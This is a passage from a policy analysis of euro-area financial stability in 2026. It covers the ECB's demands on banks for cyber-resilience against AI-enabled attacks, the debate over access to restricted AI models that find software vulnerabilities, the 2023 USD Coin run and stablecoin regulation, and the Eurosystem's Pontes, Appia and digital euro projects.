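- monitoring networks and access records more closely, and using AI for defence with human oversight
- checking that suppliers are ready for faster patching, and writing this into contracts where necessary
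- making sure that budgets, staffing and training are sufficient.

The longer-term measures included replacing outdated technology, dividing networks into smaller segments and improving recovery after an attack. Buch advised banks to assume that attackers will get through their outer defences. She suggested exercises in which attacks come quickly and in large numbers, exploit unknown flaws, destroy data or disable a cloud provider.

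She also suggested that banks consider whether their lending policies still reflect the risk, since attacks can hit borrowers too. This part of the letter extends the reassessment beyond the banks' own computers, but it got little attention.

Most of this was already good practice, and Buch acknowledged that the developments "do not introduce entirely new risks". The new elements were the deadline, the demand for named responsibilities, and the ECB's promise to compare the plans and tell banks what it had learned. She also promised a separate letter about the threat quantum computers pose to encryption, and told banks to start preparing for new encryption methods now.

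In return, the ECB postponed some of its own demands. It moved the deadline for its annual IT risk questionnaire from September 2026 to February 2027. It would consider changes to inspections and other reviews case by case, including later deadlines for repairs that were unrelated to the priorities but needed the same specialists. AFME had asked for more than this on 26 May, though the ECB met some of its requests in part:

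| AFME's request in May | The ECB's letter in July |
|---|---|
| Cancel the 2026 IT risk questionnaire | Postponed to February 2027 |
| Delay on-site inspections | Case by case |
| Delay threat-led penetration tests | No specific mention |
| Let banks accept more downtime for patching | Boards may need to revisit their risk tolerances |
| Press infrastructure operators and critical suppliers to prepare | Banks should check their own suppliers |
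| Give assurance about the ECB's own platforms | No mention |

The ECB had begun assessing the plans by 9 November. In its *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026), a briefing for a meeting of the euro area's finance ministers, the ECB said it would identify areas for improvement and share good practices with the industry. The briefing included no results, and the ECB does not appear to have published any by early December. However, it had promised its conclusions only to the banks and may share them privately.

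Two other announcements that month give little evidence of whether the letter worked. On 19 November the ECB (2026) announced that its supervisory priorities would focus on banks' financial and operational resilience. The next day Walker reported poor results from the ECB's annual review, which shows how much work banks had to do but was separate from the assessment of the action plans. Better measures would be how quickly banks patch critical flaws now compared with the spring, and how many of the weaknesses known in July they have since fixed.

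In a speech on 30 September, Lagarde said that most AI in finance still had limited autonomy, but that AI agents were beginning to take on more discretion. Her examples included looking for weaknesses in the systems that trading depends on, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026). The ECB also continued to cover the subject in its financial stability work, with a special feature by Wendelborn on 16 November (*Decoding the cyber-AI nexus*, 2026).

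### The Eurosystem's own systems

Escrivá spoke of "our financial infrastructure", but the ECB's letter to banks doesn't apply to T2, T2S or the other systems that the Eurosystem runs itself. A bank could comply fully with the letter and still be unable to make payments if T2 stopped working.

In its letter of 26 May, AFME asked the ECB to give the industry "greater assurance" that the ECB's own platforms had the latest protection. It also wanted the ECB to put pressure on clearing houses, depositories and important technology suppliers, and to work with other authorities on energy, telecoms, water and transport. Banks can't operate without these services and have little power to make them more secure.

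AFME was also worried about the confidential information regulators hold about banks. The ECB's July letter made this concern more pressing because it required the largest banks in the euro area to send the ECB documents about their cyber defences and planned improvements by 31 October. Even without technical details, a collection of such plans would be valuable to an attacker.

AFME addressed its request to the ECB's head of non-financial risk, who deals with bank supervision, so it may have reached the wrong part of the ECB for an answer about payment systems. No other part of the ECB appears to have replied publicly on this point.

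The ESRB came closest to issuing an official instruction. It wrote that "public and private operators should thoroughly review and update their cybersecurity frameworks", and that the authorities overseeing them should make sure the systems are adequately protected. The passage concerns payment and settlement systems and other market infrastructure, and "public" clearly includes the Eurosystem. This is very close to what Escrivá had called for in May, and he sat on the board that adopted it. But the ESRB did not ask operators to report back, so the warning gives outsiders no way to tell whether they carried out the review.

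The Eurosystem already had a framework that could accommodate a reassessment. The ECB's *Cyber resilience and financial market infrastructures* describes a strategy that the Governing Council revised in March 2024. It covers TARGET Services and the payment systems, card schemes and other infrastructure that the Eurosystem oversees, and aims to improve their readiness and help them work together. The revision came two years before Mythos, so it was not a response to the new models. The strategy may well be broad enough to deal with them, as DORA is for banks, but someone would still have to update its assumptions about attackers.

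The operators also have a forum where they could discuss this. The ECB's *Euro Cyber Resilience Board for pan-European Financial Infrastructures* describes a board that brings together financial infrastructures, central banks and critical service providers. Since 2020 its members have shared intelligence about attacks through a scheme that includes the EU's cybersecurity agency and its police agency, Europol. In August 2026 the latest meeting listed on the board's page was from 16 May 2025, though members may have met or exchanged warnings since then.

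In a footnote to his June speech, Elderson said supervisors had run cyber exercises since 2023 to practise detecting an incident, sharing information and coordinating their response, including when the incident might also affect the ECB's and national authorities' own systems. These exercises would help supervisors manage a crisis, but they don't show how well T2 would withstand an attack or how quickly its operators could restore clean data.

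The Eurosystem also has more to protect than it did in May. In September it launched Pontes, which lets buyers and sellers of tokenised assets (securities and other assets recorded as digital tokens) settle in central bank money. A new system can have modern defences from the start, but it also brings new code and connections.

Eurosystem staff may have examined T2 closely since April, with or without the latest AI models, so none of this proves that the Eurosystem neglected its own infrastructure. Operators have good reasons to keep such work quiet, because a published list of weaknesses would help attackers, and even announcing which parts they are checking could reveal something.

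The ECB could still give AFME some assurance without revealing anything useful to attackers. It could say that it had finished a review, that independent testers with access to comparable models had taken part, and what share of the serious findings it had fixed. It reported similarly on its repairs after the February 2025 outage. The ECB asks banks for a plan with deadlines and named responsibilities, but no comparable plan for TARGET Services is public.

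### Who should get the strongest models

In June, the ESRB made the Banco de España's request for wider access more formal by calling for timely and proportionate access for the EU and its member states. In early July, TechCentral.ie's *ECB requires banks to submit AI cyber strategy by 31 October* (2026) still described the restricted versions as unavailable to euro-area banks.

The question was also going to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation among the world's large economies. AI Pulse Daily Brief (2026), a newsletter, advised banks to settle their position before an FSB briefing, where it expected questions about Glasswing access and how often firms deal with vulnerabilities. The FSB's consultation of 10 June, which Buch cited in her reply to De Masi, is about how financial firms should adopt AI responsibly, not who may use a model that its maker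 has held back.

Banks have good reason to want access. Glasswing's partners include companies that make or maintain much of the software banks buy, so a bank in Madrid benefits when Microsoft or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw. But nobody else will fix the programs that the bank wrote itself 20 years ago, or notice that it has connected two safe products in an unsafe way. American banks were finding problems in their own systems. With access, European banks could have done the same, and would have had some time to make repairs before attackers got similar tools.

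Authorities also need access, because a supervisor who has never used such a model has to rely on what its maker and a few outside testers say about it, and will find it harder to judge whether a bank's plan is adequate. The testers whom banks hire to simulate attacks need access for the same reason. The central banks that run T2 arguably have the strongest claim, since a flaw in T2 could affect everyone who uses it.

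The best argument for restriction is that every additional user is another possible leak. If each organisation with access had a 0.1% chance per month of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one doing so in a given month would be about 5% with 50 organisations. It would be about 18% with 200, roughly the number after Anthropic expanded the scheme in June. The 0.1% is invented, but the reported breach through one of Anthropic's suppliers suggests that the danger is real. The ESRB itself expects criminals to obtain comparable models eventually, possibly through leaks or theft.

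Elderson was right that banks without Mythos had plenty to do. Some banks had still not dealt with everything the ECB found in its 2024 stress test, and finding more flaws would not have made them safer unless they could repair flaws faster.

Lagarde's call in June for global AI governance modelled on nuclear non-proliferation is in tension with the ESRB's request for wider access. The nuclear treaty is meant to limit weapons while letting countries share in peaceful uses of the technology. Peaceful and harmful uses of these AI models are much harder to separate, because the ability to find flaws helps both people who want to repair them and people who want to exploit them. An AI company can check who its customers are and monitor what they do, but only while the model stays on its own computers.

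A reasonable compromise is to widen access in stages, starting with organisations that many others depend on and that can act on the results. Anthropic has moved in this direction with its June expansion and the access levels it introduced in October. A euro-area bank's security team could presumably apply for those levels. Models on general sale are also catching up, so the disadvantage that Elderson described in May has probably shrunk. The remaining disadvantage depends mostly on how much the filters let a bank's defenders do and how long they have to wait for the next model.

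Wider access would not end Europe's dependence on American AI companies and could deepen it. By Escrivá's test, Mythos was close to a choke point in April, when one company controlled it tightly and nothing else matched it. GPT-5.5 left Anthropic with less power over its customers but did little to reduce Europe's dependence, because OpenAI is American too. If euro-area banks come to rely on such models to find flaws and monitor their networks, losing access during a dispute would hurt them more than never having had it. The ESRB asked for access to foreign models and warned about reliance on a handful of AI providers, but it didn't say how to get that access without increasing that reliance. Banks could reduce the risk by using models from more than one supplier and keeping enough skilled staff to work without them, which would cost more and be hardest for small banks.

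## Whether confidence in stablecoins is bound to be fragile

Escrivá's other claim at Roda de Bará, that stablecoins cannot anchor the monetary system, took him one sentence. Written out in steps, the argument goes like this:

1. A stablecoin holds its value because people believe that the assets behind it exist and that the issuer can turn them into cash.
2. That belief can vanish in a crisis, when holders most need it.
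3. The anchor of a monetary system has to keep its full value in a crisis.
4. So a stablecoin cannot be the anchor.

Escrivá did not state the third step, but his conclusion needs it. If better reserves, stricter laws or a central bank loan could keep holders from panicking, the weakness would come from how governments and companies have set stablecoins up, and his words "by their nature" would be wrong.

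### How a token stays at one dollar

A trading firm that wants one million tokens, each worth a dollar, sends the issuer $1 million. The issuer creates the tokens and adds the money to its reserves, which are usually short-term US government debt and bank deposits. When the firm wants its money back, it returns the tokens, and the issuer destroys them and pays the full promised value of one dollar each, which is called redemption at par.

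Most holders cannot redeem tokens themselves. Issuers such as Circle, the American company behind USD Coin, deal directly with a limited number of institutions, and everyone else buys and sells on exchanges. The institutions keep the exchange price close to a dollar, but only while the issuer is redeeming tokens. If the price slips to 98 cents, an institution can buy a million tokens for $980,000 and redeem them for $1 million. Its buying pushes the price back up.

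A run can start if holders merely suspect a shortfall. Suppose an issuer has 100 tokens outstanding and $100 in reserves, and $8 of the reserves gets stuck in a failed bank. If the holders shared the loss equally, each token would be worth 92 cents. But the issuer pays the first holders to redeem a full dollar per token. After they redeem 50 tokens, $42 is left for the other 50, or 84 cents each. After 80, the last 20 are worth 60 cents each. Even a holder who thinks the $8 will probably be recovered has a reason to redeem early, because doing so costs almost nothing and may avoid a large loss.

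### USD Coin in March 2023

The best-documented run on a large stablecoin began with the failure of Silicon Valley Bank. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion from the California bank in a single day, and US authorities took it over at 11:37 a.m. New York time on Friday 10 March 2023. *In the Shadow of Bank Runs* (Du, Sonawane and Watsky, 2025) uses hourly records to show that redemptions of USD Coin jumped within hours of the takeover. Circle, which issues the coin, did not announce until about ten that evening that it could not withdraw $3.3 billion of its reserves from the bank.

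Circle then largely stopped redeeming tokens for the weekend, saying that redemptions depended on US banking hours. Holders who wanted to cash out had to find a buyer, and hourly trading in USD Coin peaked at nearly $2 billion on Saturday. The price fell to 86 cents according to Du and colleagues, or 87.7 cents according to Lagarde. The two figures presumably come from different exchanges or price records.

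Small holders and institutions behaved differently. *Stablecoin Integration and Stress Transmission Through Crypto-Asset Service Providers* (2026), which uses Austrian data, finds unusually many small deposits of USD Coin at crypto firms during the crisis, a sign that many ordinary holders were trying to get rid of the coin. Institutions, which could redeem tokens with Circle, withdrew them from the firms instead.

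The price fell further than the known loss could justify. Circle's *$3.3 Billion of USDC Reserve Risk Removed, Dollar De-peg Closes* (2023) put the reserves at $32.4 billion in US Treasury bills and $9.7 billion in cash, a total of $42.1 billion. Losing the whole $3.3 billion would have left $38.8 billion, or about 92 cents per token. A buyer at 87.7 cents who could wait would have made about 5% even after that loss, and 14% if the token returned to par.

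Some sellers may have feared that other banks holding Circle's cash would fail too. If Circle had lost all its cash, each token would have had 77 cents behind it. Others may have expected to be late in the queue to redeem. The backing for each remaining token would have fallen to 87.7 cents only if earlier holders had redeemed about $15 billion at full value, more than a third of the total. And some people probably needed dollars on Saturday and sold at whatever price they could get. Circle could not have covered the missing deposit from its own funds. At the end of 2023 its shareholders' equity was $0.34 billion, about a tenth of that deposit.

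On Saturday Circle promised to cover any shortfall, with outside capital if necessary, which lifted the price, but not back to par. Coinbase, a large American crypto exchange, offered a $3 billion backstop, according to *Coinbase offered $3B backstop to Circle in bid to stabilize USDC* (Roberts, 2023). At 18:15 on Sunday, the US Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the deposit insurer announced that all of Silicon Valley Bank's depositors would get their money back, including those with deposits above the insurance limit. USD Coin rose sharply and returned to par on Monday 13 March, once Circle resumed redemptions. By Wednesday Circle had paid out $3.8 billion and issued $0.8 billion of new tokens.

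The authorities had guaranteed the bank's depositors, not USD Coin holders, but Circle was one of those depositors, so the guarantee restored its reserves. Because Circle got all its money back, nobody found out whether a private rescue would have been enough. Du and colleagues think that without public intervention, the pressure might have grown and Circle might have had to sell Treasury bills during a banking crisis.

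The episode fits Escrivá's second step. Most of the reserves were safe throughout, but holders could not exchange a token for a dollar during the two days when they most wanted to. It fits his larger argument less well, because the trouble started in the regulated banking system. Circle's chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, wanted digital currencies to hold full reserves insulated from the risks of ordinary banks, the opposite of the lesson a central banker would draw.

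### How the trouble spread to other tokens

Dai, another stablecoin, also lost its peg, although it had no money at Silicon Valley Bank. Its backing consisted largely of other crypto-assets, and its issuer, MakerDAO, ran an automated facility that swapped one USD Coin for one new Dai. This normally kept Dai at a dollar. When USD Coin fell, the facility kept accepting it at full value, so holders rushed to swap it and used up the daily limit of 950 million tokens on both Friday and Saturday. The swaps added a large amount of USD Coin to Dai's backing, and Dai's price fell too.

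Traders then bought cheap Dai and used similar facilities to exchange it at par for two smaller stablecoins, USDP and GUSD. They took out more than half of all USDP, and its price fell to about 91 cents. MakerDAO's members took just over two hours to vote for tighter limits, but the organisation's rules delayed any change by 48 hours. The crisis was nearly over by the time the new limits took effect on Monday.

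Tether, the largest stablecoin, rose slightly above a dollar that weekend as people moved into it, so holders had lost confidence in particular tokens, not in stablecoins altogether. Demand can also rise in an emergency. Lagarde cites a report that Tether traded at up to about $1.40 on some peer-to-peer exchanges after the US attack on Venezuela in January 2026. This counts against the idea that confidence must vanish in a crisis, though Escrivá said only that it can. The premium was also a form of instability, since anyone who paid $1.40 stood to lose 40 cents when the price returned to normal.

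### Lagarde's case the day before

Escrivá's closing speech relied on Lagarde's keynote at the forum on 8 May. She argued that advocates of European stablecoins conflate two functions of a stablecoin. Its monetary function is to let more people hold and send a currency, including people abroad without access to a bank in that currency. Its technological function is to serve as cash on shared digital ledgers, where a buyer can exchange stablecoins for a tokenised bond in a single step, so that neither side can hand over its asset without receiving the other's.

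Lagarde said that close to 98% of stablecoins are in dollars and that two issuers, Tether and Circle, control nearly 90% of the market. Issuers buy US government debt for their reserves, so growth in dollar stablecoins lowers the US government's borrowing costs. She cited research by Ahmed and Aldasoro which finds that an inflow of $3.5 billion lowers the yield on three-month Treasury bills by about 0.025 to 0.035 percentage points. According to the same research, as cited by Du and colleagues, outflows raise yields two to three times as much as inflows lower them. A run on a large stablecoin could therefore push down the price of the assets its issuer was trying to sell.

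Euro stablecoins might bring European governments some of the same benefits, but Lagarde thought the drawbacks would be greater. One is the danger of runs, and her main example was USD Coin. She was particularly worried about tokens issued jointly by a company in the EU and an affiliate outside it. Suppose the EU company has issued $2 billion of such a token and holds $2 billion in reserves, while the affiliate has issued $8 billion. The tokens are identical, but EU law gives holders better protection and bans redemption fees, so in a panic holders anywhere have reason to redeem in the EU. If they redeem all of the EU company's tokens and a quarter of the affiliate's there, the EU company owes $4 billion but has only $2 billion. The affiliate could send money, but in a crisis its own regulator might prefer to keep that money at home.

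The other risk is to bank lending. If a family moves €1,000 from a savings account into a euro stablecoin, the issuer puts part of the money in a bank and buys bonds with the rest, and whoever sold the bonds probably banks the proceeds. The money stays in the banking system, but the family's bank loses a deposit that would probably have stayed for years, and banks get back large deposits from issuers and investors, who move their money more readily and want more interest. Lagarde cited an ECB working paper by Altavilla and colleagues, which finds that a large-scale shift from deposits to stablecoins would weaken lending to firms and make the ECB's interest rate decisions less effective. European firms depend more on bank loans than American firms do, so the effect would matter more in Europe.

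"Large-scale" is an important condition. EconoTimes' *ECB finds stablecoins reach 5% of euro area consumers in survey* (2026) reports ECB research from November which found that 5% of euro-area consumers held stablecoins in August 2025 and that these holdings posed only limited risks to financial stability. Most of the holdings were presumably in dollars, since few euro tokens exist. The bank-lending argument is therefore a reason to limit or shape future growth, but it isn't evidence that stablecoins have done damage so far.

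Lagarde was more favourable to the technology. The EU had 295 trading venues and 32 securities depositories in 2023, while the United States had one depository, and shared ledgers could help join up the European market. But she said stablecoins were a poor basis for settlement, because they can lose their peg and several competing tokens would split the market. She wanted central bank money on the new ledgers, which the Eurosystem's Pontes and Appia projects are meant to provide, with private tokens working alongside it. She did not want to get rid of stablecoins, and they could still be quite useful even if she is right that settlement should be anchored in central bank money.

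The market has shrunk since she spoke. She put it at more than $300 billion, but EconoTimes' *Aptos Leads Weekly Chain Gains as Stablecoin Capitalization Reaches $283.62 Billion* (2026) gives a lower total for 27 November. According to CoinLab's *Stablecoin supply is down $20.8B in 2026, first annual drop since 2023* (2026), the market was on course for its first yearly decline in three years. The drop in the 30 days to 12 November was the steepest since May 2022, according to EconoTimes' *Dollar Stablecoin Supply Falls $14.86 Billion Over 30 Days* (2026). Tether was then at $175.65 billion and USD Coin at $69.89 billion.

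Issuers destroy tokens when they redeem them, so a fall in supply means that they are paying out more than they take in. The November fall was about 5% of the market in a month. In March 2023, Circle's net redemptions reached about 7% of its reserves within three days. The November fall suggests that redemption works well enough when holders are not in a hurry, but Escrivá's argument is about sudden rushes to redeem.

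### Bank deposits need confidence too

An obvious reply to Escrivá is that stablecoins do depend on confidence, but so does the bank money people already use. Silicon Valley Bank lost its depositors' confidence faster than Circle lost its customers'. Banks also hold riskier assets than a well-run stablecoin issuer does, because they make loans that last for years while promising to repay depositors on demand, whereas most of Circle's reserves were in short-term government debt.

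Bank deposits are protected mostly by public support. Because of deposit insurance, most customers have no reason to join a run, and a central bank can lend to a sound bank that is short of cash. Stablecoin holders have no such insurance, and neither the EU nor the United States gives issuers access to emergency central bank loans. Halting withdrawals is also less effective for a stablecoin. Closing a bank for a weekend stops the run, but when Circle suspended redemptions, trading moved to exchanges, where everyone could watch the price fall.

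Escrivá could accept all this, because he treats central bank money, not bank deposits, as the anchor. But the comparison makes the phrase "by their nature" harder to defend, because bank deposits became safer when governments built institutions around them, and governments could in principle do something similar for stablecoins.

*A new strategy to contain stablecoin risks in the European Union* (2026), a policy brief from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, recommends that the ECB give regulated stablecoin issuers access to its balance sheet, including its emergency lending. Britain has proposed that issuers of the most important stablecoins keep at least 40% of their backing at the Bank of England, and is considering whether to lend to them. If a central bank stood ready to lend against an issuer's government bonds, the issuer could repay every holder during a panic without dumping the bonds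 on the market, so most holders would have little reason to run.

These proposals might well defeat the second step of the argument. Yet the more a stablecoin relies on central bank support, the less it looks like an independent anchor. Escrivá's conclusion can also be right even if he is wrong that stablecoins are fragile by nature, because a simpler argument for it does not depend on panics. A euro stablecoin is a promise to pay a euro, so even one that never lost a cent would take its value from money that someone else issues.

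Public issuers can lose trust as well. Schnabel (2026), in *From money market funds to stablecoins*, gave the example of the Bank of Amsterdam, a public deposit bank whose "bank money" was a leading international currency for more than a century. This money, which she described as an early form of stablecoin, declined when people lost confidence in the assets behind it. The comparison with the ECB is imperfect because the ECB issues the euro and does not have to redeem it for anything else. But inflation can still make people lose faith in a currency, and Escrivá's emphasis on credible monetary policy implies that central banks also have to earn trust.

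### What the new laws fix

Since the run on USD Coin, the EU and the United States have both regulated what issuers may do. The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) has covered stablecoins since 2024, and the US GENIUS Act became law in July 2025. Supporters of regulation attack the claim that confidence can vanish: if holders know that the reserves are safe and that they have a legal right to redeem, they should be slower to panic. Bruegel compared the main rules as they stood in May 2026:

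| | MiCA (EU) | GENIUS Act (US) |
|---|---|---|
| Reserves | One for one, protected if the issuer goes bankrupt | The same |
| Bank deposits | At least 30% of reserves, or 60% for "significant" issuers | Allowed, with no minimum |
| Government debt | No ban on longer-term bonds | Short-term only |
| Redemption | At par, normally without fees | At par, with disclosed fees allowed |
| Interest for holders | Banned for issuers and for exchanges | Banned for issuers, unclear for others |
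| Payments in foreign-currency tokens | Capped at 1 million transactions or €200 million a day | No cap |
| Emergency central bank loans to issuers | No | No |

The rules would have helped with some dangers, such as an issuer that keeps too little in reserve or invests in risky assets. They seem less likely to protect against what happened to Circle, because its reserves were in Treasury bills and cash, which the GENIUS Act allows. MiCA would have required Circle to keep more money in banks. It held $9.7 billion of its $42.1 billion in reserves as cash, while the 30% minimum would have been $12.6 billion and the 60% minimum $25.3 billion. MiCA does limit how much an issuer can keep in one place, which would reduce the damage from a single failure. But if several banks were in trouble at once, the deposit rule could turn a banking crisis into a run on stablecoins. Trouble could also spread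 from stablecoins to banks, since an issuer facing heavy redemptions would withdraw its deposits.

Cryptured's *ECB repeats stablecoin reserve liquidity reform call* (2026) reports that the ECB again asked the EU in November to replace the deposit minimums with requirements on how quickly issuers can raise cash. The rule had not changed by late November. Bruegel, which criticises the ECB and EU policy, also wants to remove the minimums.

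As of May, neither law specified how fast an issuer must redeem its stablecoins. MiCA doesn't explicitly define timely redemption, and the GENIUS Act left the details to regulators. The speed of redemption matters because USD Coin reached its low only after Circle had stopped redeeming it. Of the two dominant stablecoins, only USD Coin complied with both laws in May, according to Bruegel. Tether, the other, is two and a half times as large.

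### Europe's banks build their own token

Joachim Nagel, who is president of Germany's Bundesbank and sits on the ECB's Governing Council with Lagarde and Escrivá, had backed euro stablecoins in February, according to The Block's *ECB's Lagarde flags euro-denominated stablecoins as financial stability risk* (2026). The euro area's central bankers were therefore publicly divided. Nagel could still accept every step of Escrivá's argument, because someone can think that stablecoins will never anchor the system and want Europeans to have one in their own currency.

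Bruegel makes the fullest case for this, arguing that discouraging euro stablecoins will push Europeans towards dollar tokens, often from issuers outside EU supervision, rather than stop them from using stablecoins. It attributes 38% of global stablecoin transactions in late 2025 to Europe, while euro tokens made up only 0.3% of supply. The regional figure is a rough estimate based on the time of day when people traded, but that imprecision cannot explain so large a gap. If tokenised markets develop around the dollar, Europe could end up settling trades in its own securities with foreign private money. Lagarde shares that fear but disagrees about the remedy, because she expects central bank money on the new ledgers to remove the need for a dollar substitute.

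Bruegel would also let issuers pay holders interest, provided the rate stays below what banks typically pay on deposits. Interest would make euro tokens more attractive, and the ceiling is meant to stop them from draining bank deposits. The ceiling would be less effective in a banking panic, when depositors care more about safety than interest. An issuer with access to the ECB might then look safer than many banks, so the support that prevents runs on stablecoins could also encourage depositors to move their money out of banks and into stablecoins.

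European banks are backing a private euro stablecoin while central bankers still disagree about stablecoins. When Lagarde spoke in early May, twelve banks were behind Qivalis, an Amsterdam joint venture that plans to issue the coin under MiCA. *37 banker, en ny valuta* (Colliander, 2026) reports that another 25 joined that month, including Nordea, Swedbank and Handelsbanken. The central banks of Sweden and Denmark have urged caution about this new kind of money. *Qivalis logra luz verde para lanzar su moneda digital en euros* (El Español, 2026) reports that Qivalis won approval to launch in October. BBVA, CaixaBank, Sabadell and four other Spanish institutions are taking part, so some of its backers are banks that Escrivá's staff help supervise.

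Unlike Circle in 2023, Qivalis is owned by banks, which can borrow from central banks. If holders began to doubt the token, the owners could in principle raise cash and lend it to Qivalis. They might be less willing to in a general banking crisis, when each would want to keep its cash for its own depositors.

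## What it means for a central bank to be the ultimate guarantor

Escrivá said that new technologies need to rely on central banks as "ultimate guarantors", but he did not define the phrase. A guarantor normally pays someone else's debt if that person cannot. Central banks do little of this. If a euro-area bank fails, a national deposit insurance scheme, not the Eurosystem, pays its customers up to €100,000 each, and no public body has promised stablecoin holders anything. Central banks instead provide a set of separate services, some of which private companies could take over.

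### What a private issuer could take over

A central bank issues the money in which other kinds of money, such as bank deposits, are promises to pay. Someone who withdraws a €100 deposit gets banknotes, which can't be redeemed for anything further. A private company could do the same only by creating its own unit and persuading people to set prices in it. Facebook came closer than most in 2019 with Libra, a planned coin that would have followed a basket of currencies, but its value would still have come from the central banks behind those currencies. A stablecoin issuer gives up this role by promising a fixed value in someone else's currency.

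Private firms already provide settlement. If bank A pays bank B €50 million through accounts that both hold at bank C, the debt between A and B is gone, and the law can stop a court from reversing the payment if A goes bankrupt the next day. But B now has a €50 million claim on C and could lose money if C fails. If the same payment goes through T2, B's claim is on the central bank, which cannot run out of euros.

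All forms of a currency nearly always have equal value. A shop in Seville charges €40 whichever bank the customer uses. Central bankers call this the singleness of money, and it depends largely on banks accepting one another's payments at par and settling in central bank money. According to Lagarde, the two dominant stablecoins usually trade within 1% of a dollar, but a 1% gap on a $10 million bond sale is $100,000. In October 2018, Tether fell to about 90 cents on some platforms.

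Private banks have kept their money at equal value without a central bank. In the second quarter of the nineteenth century, the Suffolk Bank of Boston redeemed other New England banks' notes at par if those banks kept deposits with it, and most of the region's notes circulated at full value for about 30 years. But this arrangement let one private bank set the terms on which its competitors' notes were redeemed at par.

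Emergency lending is harder for private lenders, because they have limited funds and want to keep them in a panic. During the American panic of 1907, J. P. Morgan and other New York bankers pooled money to rescue weaker firms. They succeeded, but the experience alarmed Congress into creating the Federal Reserve six years later. The Eurosystem lends euros by adding to a bank's balance, so it can always lend more, but it asks for collateral and is not supposed to keep insolvent banks running.

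It also can't create dollars. Since nearly all stablecoins are in dollars, only the Federal Reserve could provide unlimited help to most issuers, either directly or by lending dollars to other central banks.

The remaining function is keeping the currency's purchasing power steady. A euro stablecoin can be worth one euro while the euro buys less every year, and its issuer can do nothing about that. A company that issued its own currency could promise low inflation, but it would earn more by issuing more, and holders would have little besides its reputation to rely on. Central banks profit from issuing money too, but the EU treaties make price stability the ECB's main duty, and the ECB has no private shareholders. Controlling inflation also limits emergency lending, because creating money to cover large losses might raise prices, though loans that banks repay need not.

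Private firms can handle settlement on most days, so "ultimate" describes the central bank's role there much less well than it describes emergency lending and issuing the money that others promise to pay.

### Central bank money on shared ledgers

A shared ledger, or distributed ledger, is a database that several organisations hold copies of and update under common rules. Banks and funds have begun to record bonds and other assets on such ledgers as digital tokens. Lagarde put the value of traditional assets on public blockchains at about $27 billion at the end of March 2026, five times as much as a year earlier. T2S still settles more than 40 times that value every day.

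The Eurosystem worries that trading will move to the ledgers while central bank money stays in T2. Piero Cipollone, a member of the ECB's Executive Board, told MEPs that private instruments might then dominate the new markets, Agence Europe reports. "Everything has to be anchored in central bank money," he said. Traders may also want central bank money on the ledgers. The lack of a widely accepted form of cash there had held tokenisation back, according to a Eurosystem survey that Lagarde cites.

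The Eurosystem has three projects for keeping central bank money in use:

| Project | Intended users | State in early December 2026 | Next steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pontes | Banks and others with access to T2 | Pilot running since 21 September | Improvements in 2027 and 2028 |
| Appia | The whole market for tokenised assets | Roadmap published in March | Blueprint in 2028 |
| Digital euro | The public | Law under negotiation | Pilot from mid-2027, possible issue in 2029 |

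Move the Needle's *ECB launches Pontes as Europe builds its own rails for tokenised finance* (2026) explains Pontes with the example of a city that sells tokenised bonds to pay for a tramline. Suppose a bank uses money it holds in T2 to buy €20 million of the bonds, which are on a private platform. Pontes connects the platform to T2 through a method called Hash-Link, which makes the exchange all-or-nothing. In such methods, the platform typically locks the bonds with a digital code, and completing the payment releases the key. If the payment fails, the bonds go back to the city.

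According to the ECB's *Pontes*, the buyer can pay in T2 or with cash tokens on a ledger that the Eurosystem runs. A token payment becomes final only when the matching transaction goes through in T2.

The public and most companies cannot pay through Pontes because they have no access to T2. But *Timeline, use cases and key milestones ahead* (Kalogeropoulos, 2026) lists uses for Pontes that include exchanging central bank money for electronic money tokens, the EU's legal term for stablecoins tied to a single official currency. A bank might therefore exchange a token, such as the one Qivalis plans, for central bank money in one step. This is perhaps the most literal case of a new technology relying on a central bank. However, Pontes does not guarantee the token's price, so someone still has to agree to give a euro for it.

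The Eurosystem tested the approach in 2024. According to Lagarde, participants carried out 50 transactions across nine jurisdictions and settled around €1.6 billion. T2 settles that much in little more than a minute, so the trials were good evidence that the connection works, but not that it can handle heavy traffic or an attack.

The ECB had promised a pilot of Pontes by the third quarter of 2026 and launched it nine days before the quarter ended. The ECB said it would invest some of its own funds in tokenised securities through the system, according to Euronews' *ECB launches 'Pontes' to settle tokenised assets in central bank money* (2026). Asset Servicing Times' *ESM hits milestone with DLT-based bond issuance on Pontes* reports that the European Stability Mechanism, the euro area's rescue fund, issued a bond on Pontes in October. Both are public institutions with a reason to support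 the project, so use by private firms will be a better test of demand.

The first version of Pontes is limited. Under Kalogeropoulos's timetable, payments would become final on the Eurosystem's own ledger in 2027, when Pontes would also adopt T2's opening hours of 22.5 hours a day, five days a week. The Eurosystem aims to offer round-the-clock service in 2028. It also plans to let banks keep tokenised balances overnight and count them towards their required reserves.

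The opening hours matter because a run can happen at a weekend, as USD Coin's did. Until Pontes opens at weekends, traders on a ledger market would have stablecoins but no central bank money during a weekend run.

Appia is a plan for the whole tokenised market, including how its platforms should work together. Lagarde said in May that its roadmap set out the path to a fully interoperable European system "by 2028". But under Kalogeropoulos's timetable, the Eurosystem will have produced only a blueprint by then, and the dates for acting on it are still "to be determined", so the new market could come considerably later.

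### The digital euro and its law

The public can hold central bank money only as banknotes. Cash fell from 68% of payments by number in 2019 to 40% in 2024, according to Agence Europe's *Valdis Dombrovskis and Piero Cipollone try to reassure some MEPs*. A bank deposit remains a promise to pay central bank money, but fewer people now exchange their deposits for cash. Cipollone described the digital euro as a way for central bank money to keep serving citizens and businesses "in the digital era" (*The digital euro*, 2025).

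Europe Sun's *European Parliament committee approves digital euro legislation* describes the draft that the Parliament's economic committee approved on 23 June by 43 votes to 14. Banks and financial technology companies would distribute the digital euro, which would pay no interest. People would use an account for online payments and a local storage device for offline ones. On the ECB's recommendation, the European Commission would cap how much each person could hold. Companies could not keep digital euros for more than 24 hours.

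These limits are meant to stop the digital euro from draining bank deposits. They would also cap how much a saver could move to the central bank in a banking panic. Banknotes have no such limit, though few people would want to keep their life savings at home.

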